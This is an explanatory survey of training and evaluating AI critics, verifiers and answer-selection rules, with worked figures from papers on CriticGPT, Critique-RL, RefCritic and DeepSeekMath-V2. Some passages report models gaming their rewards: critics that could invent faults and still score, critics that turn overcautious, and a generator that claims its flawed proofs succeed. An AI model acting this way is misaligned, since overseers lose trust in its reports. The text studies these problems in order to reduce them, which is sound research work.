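The correct answers used to test a critic should come from the generator the system will use, and be mixed with wrong ones under the same prompt. Someone should also read the objections, because a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning, and an objection to that reasoning isn't invented.

Suppose the critic objects to 30 of 200 right answers and 120 of 200 wrong ones. Its invented-objection rate is 15 per cent, with a margin of about five points either way, and it detects 60 per cent of errors. In this test, where half the answers are wrong, four in five objections are sound. But if 90 per cent of the generator's answers are right in actual use, the critic will raise 135 invented objections and 60 sound ones per 1,000 answers, so more than two thirds of its objections will be invented.

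A low rate is not enough either, because a critic that never objects has a rate of zero. Zhang had OLMo-3-7B decide whether to keep or change its mathematics answers. It never called for a change, although 786 of the 1,319 answers were wrong.

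## Training a model to be a critic

Changing the prompt does not reliably control how often a critic objects. Training gives more control, but it moves the critic only towards whatever the training rewards. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example critiques. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own critiques, each critique receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely.

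A developer can base the reward on people's ratings of the critique, on whether the critic correctly classified the answer as right or wrong, on whether it found the error, or on whether the generator wrote a better answer after reading the critique. A poor critique can earn any of these rewards. The table gives examples of such critiques for the coat problem, where the wrong answer is £96.

| Basis of the reward | What the developer needs | A poor critique that could still score well |
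|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | People who can tell good critiques from bad ones | A confident, well-written objection that is false |
| Correct verdict | Answers marked right or wrong | "Wrong, because the shop forgot to add tax" |
| Location of the error | Answers with the faulty step marked | "The mistake is in the line about percentages", with no reason |
| Better revision | A way to score the revised answer | "Try again", if the generator then happens to reach £100 |

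### Learning from human critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on human-written critiques of summaries. The same models also learned to write summaries and to classify them as flawed or sound.

One experiment tested whether the model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Labellers looked for as many flaws as they could, either with eight critiques from the model or with none. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to spot. Labellers found that flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. They also made more valid criticisms per summary with help, 0.96 compared with 0.62. The summary's writer considered 71 per cent of their criticisms valid with help and 73 per cent without, so the labellers were not just accepting more bad criticisms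 from the model.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state the flaws it detects. A model might correctly classify a summary as flawed but then criticise something trivial, which limits how much it can help a person. The same model learned both tasks, so a difference in knowledge could not explain a gap between detecting flaws and stating them. They found no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not express in critiques.

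The critiques also helped large models improve their own summaries. But when Saunders and colleagues gave both methods roughly equal compute, writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well.

### Planted bugs and human ratings

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used people's ratings as a reward to train CriticGPT, a critic from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Raters may be unable to check an obscure objection, or may not notice what a critique has missed, so the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code and describe each one. They also asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

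The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it included invented or trivial problems, and how helpful it was overall. A *reward model* learned to predict the overall rating, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings. Finding the planted bug therefore earned a reward only through its effect on the overall rating. The planted bugs still mattered, since raters agreed with one another more when they knew what the bug was, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on automated tests.

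Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors in 63 per cent of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80 per cent on code with planted bugs. The lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because the critic was trained mostly on planted bugs. The human reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program but made fewer comments than CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues consider the main reason the reviewers found fewer bugs.

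CriticGPT's developers estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a ChatGPT model without critic training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

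### Thoroughness and false alarms

CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than prompted ChatGPT, but still far more than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or edit its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable without retraining the critic. Their search procedure generates 28 critiques, repeatedly forcing the critic to quote another passage of code and comment on it. It then keeps the critique with the highest value of

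reward model's score + w × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and has three comments, while another scores 1.4 and has six. With w at 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 2.3 against 2.0. With w at 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, at 3.2 against 2.9. McAleese and colleagues did not determine which value of w would be best for training other models, because that would require a separate training run for each value. A higher w is more tolerable when a reviewer can discard false objections than when a generator acts on every objection.

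### Rewarding a better revision

A developer can avoid rating critiques altogether by scoring what the generator does with them. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). The generator writes M revisions in response to each critique, and a judge model compares every revision with the original answer. The critique's reward, or utility, is

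utility = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M,

where s is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. If three of five revisions win, one ties and one loses, the utility is 0.7. Yu and colleagues used four critiques per answer and five revisions per critique, and had the judge make each comparison twice with the order reversed.

The training target multiplies the probability of each critique by exp(utility/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. The constant β limits how far the critic moves from its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, for example, a critique with a utility of 0.8 becomes about 20 times more likely relative to one with a utility of 0.5.

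The main comparison was with a critic trained on a model's preferences between critiques. The table shows results, in per cent, with Llama-3-8B as the critic, averaged over five generators. The first column of figures gives the share of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the original, counting ties as half, across five kinds of task. The other columns give accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

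| Critic | Revision preferred | MATH | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answer | – | 17.1 | 42.1 | 39.7 |
| None, generator revises alone | 72.6 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 75.8 | 25.4 | 58.1 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 21.9 | 60.8 | 45.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on better revisions | 84.3 | 32.3 | 71.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, untrained | 82.2 | 36.9 | 76.1 | 58.0 |

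At the same model size, rewarding the critic for better revisions clearly beat rewarding it for preferred critiques. The trained 8B model also led the untrained 70B model on GPT-4's preferences, but it trailed by about five points on each of the three accuracy tests. A developer who cares about right answers should measure accuracy directly, even when the reward is based on preferences.

People's preferences between critiques were also a poor guide to the quality of the resulting revisions. In a human evaluation on 200 answers, people preferred RCO's critiques to the 70B model's by 66 to 15.5 per cent, but to the preference-trained critic's by only 38 to 29.5 per cent; the rest were ties. The preference-trained critic therefore seems to have written more appealing critiques than the 70B model. Yet RCO's critiques led to better revisions than either critic's, by about 20 points in both cases.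 Yu and colleagues found that the preference-trained critic often gave a fuller analysis but vaguer suggestions.

### Why good revisions do not guarantee good verdicts

A critic trained only on revisions may still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Critique-RL* by trying three rewards on school mathematics problems, using an answer key to score the revisions. They kept the generator fixed during training, whereas some other methods train the generator and critic together against a judge.

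| Reward | Wrong answer repaired | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled | Wrong answer still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in accuracy | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When the critic was rewarded for final accuracy or for change in accuracy, it became too cautious. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. The correction reward led the generator to correct more wrong answers but did little to keep it from changing right ones to wrong. Under every reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

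Suppose, for example, that an objection leads the generator to repair 10 per cent of wrong answers and spoil 30 per cent of right ones, and that approval leaves an answer unchanged. By the break-even formula given earlier for debate, an objection then raises expected accuracy only if the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be wrong. A critic that maximises final accuracy should therefore approve an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be wrong. Rewarding the change in accuracy gives the same result, because it only subtracts the accuracy of the original answer, which the critic cannot affect. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer lowers the reward by only 0.2, so objecting raises the expected reward whenever the answer is more than 37.5 per cent likely to be wrong, which includes many answers that are probably right.

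These policies maximise their rewards with this generator, but they will mislead a judge or user who reads the verdict as a statement about the answer. They may also work badly with a different generator. The reward is noisy, because a generator may ignore a sound objection or correct its answer after an irrelevant one.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

Xi and colleagues' remedy, Critique-RL, trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the reward is 1 if the critic's verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An objection then pays when the answer is more likely wrong than right, however well the generator revises. In the second stage, the critic maximises

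final accuracy + β₁ × correct verdict − β₂ × distance from the first-stage critic.

The last term penalises changes in the critic's output probabilities, so that learning to give useful advice does not undo what the critic learned about verdicts. The table compares critics based on Qwen2.5-7B, with a generator built from the same model. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revision. Each cell gives the accuracy after revision, then the accuracy of the critic's verdicts, in per cent.

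| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.8 / 67.6 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 59.5 / 68.7 |
| CTRL | 53.9 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 83.4 | 65.0 / 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 / 85.2 | 87.7 / 90.4 | 65.8 / 78.1 |

The reported average gain of 9.02 points is over having no critic; the average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points. An experiment with a 3B model supports keeping the verdict reward in the second stage. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, verdict accuracy was 68.2 per cent after the first stage. It rose to 69.9 per cent with the full second stage, but fell to 61.6 per cent when Xi and colleagues removed both the verdict reward and the penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic.

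In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) started from a critic whose verdicts had improved but whose advice had not. They had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on critiques from a stronger model and tested it on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The accuracy of its verdicts rose from 51.8 to 80.6 per cent, but the accuracy of the revised answers rose only from 14.5 to 15.0 per cent. The verdict accuracy may overstate the critic's skill, because the generator solved only 14.4 per cent of these problems. If the test used an ordinary sample of its answers, a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 86 per cent.

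RefCritic then used reinforcement learning with the reward

J + λ × R.

J is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R is the share of revisions that are right, but it counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic rejected it. If the critic rejects £96 for the coat and six of eight revisions reach £100, the reward with λ at 1 is 1.75. If it approves £96, the reward is zero. The formula slightly favours objections, because only a correct rejection can earn more than 1.

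Generating revisions during training takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps on the verdict reward alone (λ = 0) and then 300 more with the revision reward added (λ = 1). Accuracy on AIME 2025 after revision rose to 21.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent when they continued with the verdict reward alone. The revision reward accounts for 1.6 of the 6.7 points gained over the untrained critic on AIME 2025, and 2.1 of the 9.9 points gained on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. With a critic based on a reasoning model, adding the revision reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and lowered it slightly on the other two sets. Most of the benefit therefore came from reinforcement learning on verdicts, which also lengthened the Qwen critic's output from about 500 to 3,500 tokens.

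Neither part of the reward required the critic to locate the error, but the critic improved at that too. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can identify the faulty step in a solution, the average score rose from 49.7 for the untrained Qwen model to 68.0 after training. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on labelled steps, scored 56.5, though it was half the size of the critic. For mathematics at least, labelling individual steps may not be worth the cost.

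### Training a critic to check in both directions

AgentV-RL, a training method that Zhang and colleagues developed in 2026, teaches a single model to check a solution both forward from the premises and backward from the conclusion. A model first writes forward and backward checks of solutions to mathematics problems, running calculations as code, and the developers keep only the checks that reach the correct verdict. The critic learns by imitating 15,000 of these checks. It then practises on 50,000 more problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

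The reward depends only on the critic's verdict, so a faulty check that reaches the right verdict earns the full reward. Tang and colleagues often saw such checks in their fine-tuned critics. Having the critic work in both directions may make them rarer, but the reward still doesn't penalise them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the critic by having it pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem, much as trained proof verifiers do for proofs. The trained Qwen3-4B critic picked a correct solution for 79.0 per cent of the MATH500 problems. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is relative to a reward model that scores each solution without written reasoning. The untrained Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason about each solution, reached 72.4 per cent, 6.6 points below the trained critic.

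That gain reflects training, code execution and more than three times as many tokens, and the paper does not cleanly separate their effects. On a set of Chinese exam problems, checking in both directions added up to 2.6 points without any training. The paper also describes a test of model size as using untrained critics, but the MATH500 scores listed there are identical to the main results for the trained critic, so at least one description must be wrong.

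### More samples and stronger generators

A trained critic should also beat other uses of the same compute. Xi and colleagues compared one cycle of answer, critique and revision with a majority vote among three answers, using three calls for each. They trained the model that produced the voted answers directly with reinforcement learning to make the baseline stronger. On MATH, the critic system scored 58.4 per cent and the vote 52.4. With twelve calls each, the scores were 65.9 and 56.8. The comparison matches calls rather than tokens, and critique and revision calls use extra tokens to read the earlier text. A generator trained to correct itself, without a separate critic, scored 56.5 per cent, much closer to the critic system's 58.4.

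Tang and colleagues instead held the number of candidate answers constant and discarded those that RefCritic rejected before taking a majority vote. With 64 answers from a 14B reasoning model, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 62.0 to 68.1 per cent. But RefCritic wrote about 8,000 tokens for each answer it read, and they did not give the plain majority vote extra samples to match that computation.

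Small critics have also helped larger generators, though only slightly. RefCritic's 14B critic raised the voting accuracy of QwQ, a larger reasoning model, by 1.5 points with 32 samples. A 7B critic trained with Critique-RL raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent on MATH-500 and from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that the critic had not trained on.

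Xi and colleagues stress that this critic's verdicts on TheoremQA were 46.6 per cent accurate, about twice the figure for the other critics. But 78.6 per cent of the generator's answers were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right more often. Given these figures, the trained critic must have accepted at least two in five of the wrong answers.

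## Selecting the answer that survives

Even after training, critics accept some wrong answers and object to some right ones. A system therefore needs a rule that turns several imperfect verdicts into one answer, or into a decision not to answer.

### Votes and consensus

The simplest rule is to count the generators' answers again after they have read the criticism. A *weighted vote* counts some voters more than others. When voters err independently and choose between two answers, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is

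log(p / (1 − p)).

In the earlier trio, one model is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are right 70 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 1.70, so they can never outvote the best one, and the weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 86.8 per cent for an unweighted majority. If a third weaker model joined, the three could outvote the best one, but only when they all agreed. The formula gives too much weight to models that share errors. It also requires measured accuracies, because a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute.

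A group can also keep talking until enough members agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared three consensus rules with four voting rules in debates among three copies of Llama-3-8B, each with its own expert persona. Under consensus, the copies refined a shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. Under voting, they discussed the question for three rounds and then chose among the proposed answers. Depending on the rule, each copy cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked. The table gives scores for most of these rules, as accuracy in per cent except on SQuAD 2.0, where they measure overlap with the reference answer. The first three question sets test knowledge and the last three test reasoning.

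| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SQuAD 2.0 | StrategyQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer with reasoning | 53.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 29.5 |
| One vote each | 53.3 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Ranked vote | 49.2 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| Points vote | 52.6 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 55.8 | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| Majority consensus | 53.2 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 59.9 | 27.8 |
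| Unanimity | 54.2 | 36.3 | 30.0 | 43.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning. Consensus led by an average of 2.8 points on the knowledge datasets, and voting led by an average of 13.2 on the reasoning datasets. Almost all of voting's lead came from two datasets: it led by 26.4 points on MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, and by 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, but by only 0.2 on StrategyQA. Most of the gap on SQuAD 2.0 arose because consensus did worse than a single answer. Consensus led by 2.3, 4.9 and 1.3 points on the individual knowledge datasets, but scores under the same decision rule often varied by two points or more between runs.

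Voting also led to longer debates, which averaged 3.38 rounds, compared with 1.42 under consensus. The extra rounds probably don't explain voting's lead, since adding rounds slightly lowered accuracy when Kaesberg and colleagues varied them separately on StrategyQA. The six question sets grouped under the broad labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" behaved quite differently, so a builder should try both rules on the questions the system will have to answer.

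### Judges and tournaments

A judge can score each candidate separately or compare candidates in pairs. In a knockout tournament, the loser of each comparison drops out. In a full tournament, the judge compares every pair, and the candidate with the most wins is selected. With many candidates, a full tournament takes far more model calls than a knockout.

| Method | Calls for n candidates | 16 candidates | 256 candidates |
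|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | n − 1 | 15 | 255 |
| Full tournament | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 | 32,640 |
| 32 scores for each candidate | 32n | 512 | 8,192 |
| Knockout to 16, then 32 scores each | (n − 16) + 512 | 512 | 752 |

A knockout needs fewer comparisons than a full tournament, but a single loss eliminates an answer. Suppose one of 16 proofs is right, and the judge prefers it to a wrong proof 80 per cent of the time. To win a knockout, it must win four comparisons in a row, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. In a full tournament, where every proof is compared with every other, it wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average, while each wrong proof wins about seven, so it can lose a few and still finish first.

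Earlier papers disagreed about whether comparing proofs or scoring them works better. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested full tournaments against 32 scores per proof with two judge models. Neither method was clearly better, and the result depended on the model and the set of proofs. One of the two sets had only 29 problems, so each problem was worth 3.4 percentage points, and only 14 of them had a correct proof among the candidates. Extra scores improved the choice up to about 32 per proof, but not beyond that. Averaging scores from different judge models generally did no better than using the best judge alone.

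Mahdavi and colleagues recommend the combination in the table's last row, a knockout followed by repeated scoring of the finalists. They tested it on 256 proofs of one hard problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, in an experiment they describe as preliminary. It selected a correct proof half the time, while a selection method without the extra computation never did.

Comparison is also useful when nobody knows the correct answer. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) describes how the AI co-scientist refines scientific hypotheses through stages of generation, reflection and ranking. But the top-ranked hypothesis still needs to be tested by experiment, because every hypothesis in the ranking could be false.

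### Repeating the same check

Another rule accepts an answer only after it has passed several checks. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate answers are right, and a critic passes 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. After one check, 270 right and 210 wrong answers remain, so 56 per cent of the survivors are right. If the checks are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the same factor:

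odds after k passes = odds before × (0.9 / 0.3)^k.

The odds that the answer is right start at 3 to 7. After three passes they are 81 to 7, or a 92 per cent chance.

Now suppose that one wrong answer in ten always fools the critic, perhaps because it contains a mistake the critic would make too. If the overall pass rate for wrong answers is still 30 per cent, the rest must pass about 22 per cent of the time. The result of a single check is the same as before, but the result of repeated checks is different, because the answers that always fool the critic pass every check.

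| Passes required | Right answers left | Wrong answers left, independent checks | Survivors that are right | Wrong answers left, one in ten always passes | Survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 210 | 56% | 210 | 56% |
| 3 | 219 | 19 | 92% | 77 | 74% |
| 5 | 177 | 2 | 99% | 70 | 72% |
| 10 | 105 | 0 | 100% | 70 | 60% |

When checks are independent, each one increases certainty in the answers that survive but discards a tenth of the remaining right answers. Three checks lose 27 per cent of the right answers, and five lose 41 per cent. If some wrong answers always pass, the fourth and later checks do more harm than good. They remove almost no wrong answers, because nearly all those left are the ones that always pass, but they still discard a tenth of the remaining right answers each time.

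Repeating a check therefore corrects the critic's inconsistency but not its consistent mistakes, just as repeated sampling does for a generator. After two or three passes, the money is better spent on a check that fails in different ways, such as a different model, a calculation run as code or a search of a source. A builder can find that point by running the critic five times on answers known to be wrong. With 200 wrong answers and the pass rates above, about one answer in 400 would pass all five checks if they were independent, so probably none would survive. If the critic passes the same one in ten every time, about 20 will survive.

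A more lenient rule rejects fewer right answers. If an answer needs to pass only three of five independent checks, 99 per cent of right answers survive, but so do 16 per cent of wrong ones.

Mahdavi and colleagues found the stubborn kind of error when they used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs of two olympiad problems. All 48 proofs were wrong. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, so most of its verdicts were right, but all seven proofs it accepted were wrong. Taking the majority of five verdicts did not solve the problem, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison. GPT-5 was a much stronger model than the one that had written the proofs.

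### Declining to answer

A system that requires several passes needs something to do when no candidate survives. It can generate more candidates, pass the question to a person, or decline to answer. Declining makes sense when a wrong answer costs more than silence. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth 0, the system should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds

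c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the answer is at least 80 per cent likely to be right. In the invented example, an answer that passes three independent checks is 92 per cent likely to be right, so the system should give it. If some wrong answers always pass, that probability is 74 per cent and the system should decline, even though a single check would not distinguish this critic from the first.

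Accuracy on the answered questions does not show how often a system declines to answer, so a report should include both that accuracy and the share of questions answered. Suppose the 1,000 candidates belong to 1,000 different questions. A system that requires three independent passes answers 238 of them and gets 219 right, an accuracy of 92 per cent. A system that answers every question gets 300 right, which is more correct answers but an accuracy of only 30 per cent.

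Generating new candidates until one passes recovers some of the lost answers, but it also gives wrong answers more chances to pass. If the generator never answers a question correctly, every candidate is wrong, and each has a 2.7 per cent chance of passing three independent checks. If the system generates up to 50 candidates and stops at the first that passes, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer is 1 − 0.973⁵⁰, or 75 per cent. With five checks, that chance is 11 per cent. The number of checks a candidate must pass should therefore rise with the number of attempts allowed.

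A decision rule can fail to select an answer even when it wasn't designed to abstain. In Kaesberg and colleagues' debates, approval voting reached no decision in 59 per cent of cases, because the models often approved every answer, which produced a tie. Consensus did better than voting on the SQuAD 2.0 questions whose answer was not in the text, and stricter forms of consensus did better still. Rules that make agreement hard may therefore suit unanswerable questions.

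### Proofs in ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires proofs, so a majority vote on final answers is of little use. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system in which the same model writes, checks and refines each proof, and a proof is accepted only after repeated checks.

1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it in a second call.
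2. A fresh prompt tells the model to act as a strict grader. It has to check every step, quote each faulty passage, and label the fault as a critical error or a gap in justification. It must not repair anything.
3. An optional call reviews the list of faults and deletes those that are not real.
4. The model revises the solution, and the grading starts again.
5. The system accepts a solution that passes five times. It declines if serious faults keep appearing.

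Huang and Yang ran this procedure several times per problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and it solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each model. For comparison, MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new contests, had each model write 32 solutions and pick its own best one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6 per cent, Grok-4 21.4 per cent and GPT-5 38.1 per cent. The budgets for the two methods were not matched. Huang and Yang offer the full proofs as evidence, so readers can check them. Their first runs with Gemini needed a hint about which method to use on two of the problems, but later runs solved both without hints, using more computation.

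MathArena ran a better-controlled test, using the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The system scored 94.5 per cent, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7 per cent. The contest took place after Huang and Yang released their code, so they could not have tuned it to the problems.

Huang and Yang did not measure their grader's error rate, but they report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. This assumes that the checks are nearly independent. They ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated calls more alike and the assumption harder to defend.

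Mahdavi and colleagues tested the grading prompt and a less strict one on 204 contest proofs that people had graded. The table gives the majority verdict of five calls.

| Model | Prompt | Accepted proofs that were right | Right proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Less strict | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Huang and Yang's | 57.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Less strict | 46.3% | 99.2% |
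| GPT-OSS-120B | Huang and Yang's | 94.1% | 45.1% |

With the strict prompt, the proofs that the stronger model accepted could be trusted, but it rejected more than half of the correct ones. Rejecting that many may be tolerable in a system that can revise and resubmit its proofs, but probably not in one that grades a fixed set.

Part of such a grader's skill may also be sensitivity to style. Mahdavi and colleagues trained the Qwen model to grade proofs, which raised the share of accepted proofs that were right from 22.9 to 54.0 per cent. They then tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers, half of which were correct. Training barely changed the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer, which rose from 60.4 to 62.6 per cent, but it cut the share of correct solutions the model accepted from 67 to 17 per cent. The model became much stricter but not clearly better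 at spotting wrong mathematics.

### A critic whose criticisms are checked

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the critic instead of relying on a prompt. Their critic lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Rewarding the critic only for an accurate score would leave the loophole described in the last section, because it could invent a fault in a bad proof and still receive the full reward. They therefore used experts' ratings of critiques to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

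The meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, they are not an outside measure. The improvement was in the reasons the critiques gave, which matter when a generator has to revise the proof.

Shao and colleagues also found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to claim success, even when the critic easily found flaws. They gave it the reward

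0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

A generator that fully admits to a worthless proof can earn 0.24, and one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing.

For the hardest problems, the trained model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each, 4,096 in all. In every later round, it takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight critiques, preferring those that report faults, and writes a new proof from each proof-critique pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

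Mathematical experts assessed the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically found the real faults in its own work.

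On these 24 problems, repeated checks by one model worked much better than they did when GPT-5 graded its 48 proofs. One possible reason is that Shao and colleagues kept retraining the critic on new proofs whose faults it might miss in a single attempt. To label those proofs, they collected many critiques of each and had the meta-verifier check any reported faults. A proof got full marks only if no critique had turned up a legitimate issue, and they sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them.

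### Research problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same idea to research mathematics. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as a loop, built on the model Gemini Deep Think, that generates, verifies and corrects a solution until it seems reliable. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aletheia autonomously solved four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published.

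*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. It grades their proofs by vote, because experts are too slow to grade thousands of them. A small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reads each attempted proof alongside the published one four times, and the attempt counts as correct if the model accepts it at least three times. The verdicts agreed with experts on more than 90 per cent of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. Paparas and colleagues appear to have tuned the grading prompt on the same 100 proofs, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

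On this benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 30.3 per cent, and Colosseum, an internal Google system that combines it with a smaller model, scored 71 per cent. GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68 per cent without Colosseum. That three-point difference is nine theorems, too few to rank Colosseum and GPT-5.6 Pro given the grader's errors. The gap between Colosseum and Gemini 3.1 Pro is far too large for grading errors to explain, but it includes the effect of extra computation.

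### Proof checkers and program tests

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that in AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for the 2024 IMO, a proof survives only if a formal proof checker certifies it. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from stated rules, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. In the terms of the invented example, the pass rate for wrong proofs is practically zero, so one pass is enough.

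A system built on Lean still needs a separate acceptance step. In *Ax-Prover* (2026), by Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, one model call writes the proof with the help of Lean's error messages, and another compiles the finished file. The second call accepts the file only if Lean reports no errors and the file contains no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. The first call could already run this check, but Breen and colleagues kept the second because the first sometimes ran out of steps or stopped while errors remained.

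A file can meet both conditions and still fail to prove the intended theorem, for example by relying on an extra axiom. HOA, a system by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, guards against this with a tool called Comparator, which confirms that the theorem in the file matches a trusted statement, limits the axioms the proof may use, and then runs the kernel. A separate model reviews the work against the original problem without seeing the reasoning of the model that wrote it. HOA accepts an answer only if it passes both checks, which fail in different ways.

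The table compares HOA to the same models working alone with coding tools. Lean proofs determined the IMO score, and hidden tests determined the score at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest.

| Model | IMO 2026, alone | IMO 2026, HOA | IOI 2026, alone | IOI 2026, HOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6/6 | 6/6 | 562/600 | 600/600 |
| Kimi K3 | 4/6 | 6/6 | 400/600 | 600/600 |
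| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4/6 | 4/6 | 347/600 | 411/600 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2/6 | 4/6 | 249/600 | 428/600 |

The strongest model had no room to improve on the IMO, but on 100 harder formal theorems it solved 34 alone and 63 with HOA. On its own, the model stopped making progress after about 30 hours, while HOA was still finding proofs late in its 150-hour run. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that HOA uses more computation than a single model, and they did not measure how often its reviewer accepts wrong answers.

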